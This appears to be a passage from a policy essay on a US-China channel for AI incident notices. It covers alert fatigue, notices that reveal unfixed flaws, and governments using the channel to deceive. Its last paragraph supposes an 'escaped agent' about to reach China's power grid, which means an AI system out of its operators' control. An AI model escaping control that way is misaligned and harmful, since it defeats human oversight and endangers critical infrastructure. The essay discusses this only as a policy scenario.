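If warnings are easy to send, officials will send more of them. Suppose only one notice a year matters. The staff can treat every notice as urgent if the channel carries ten a year. At ten a week, 519 of the year's 520 will be routine, and the staff may stop hurrying. A rule that nobody gets into trouble for an unnecessary notice makes this worse, because officials who want to protect themselves will send everything. Elmgren and Koh's tiers would help if the most serious notices set off an alarm and the rest waited for a weekly summary.

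Even a short form can reveal secrets, especially if its removal instructions point to an unfixed flaw. American companies would also worry about who reads their notices in Beijing. Elmgren and Koh recommend that the Cyberspace Administration take part only as a state body and not as a party organ, but the same officials could still read the notices. A sender should assume that the other country's intelligence services will read every notice. The form can leave out the cause and the model's design at first, since the port can restart its cranes without them.

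A government could also use the channel to deceive. It could describe an attack as an accident, blame a third country, or invent a threat to make its rival shut down its own systems. The Jamestown Foundation lists controlling the narrative and influencing other states' actions among the benefits Beijing sees in military hotlines. Washington could be tempted to use the channel this way too. Authentication does not protect against these lies, because the messages really do come from the other government.

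Checking a notice before acting on it limits the damage a false one can do. In the port example, the engineers could confirm the server addresses within minutes and test the removal instructions on one machine. A warning of an attack that hasn't started is harder to check. If Washington told Beijing that an escaped agent was about to reach China's power grid, Chinese officials would have to choose between disconnecting equipment on a rival's word and waiting. Washington would benefit even from a false warning if it could watch which systems they disconnected first.
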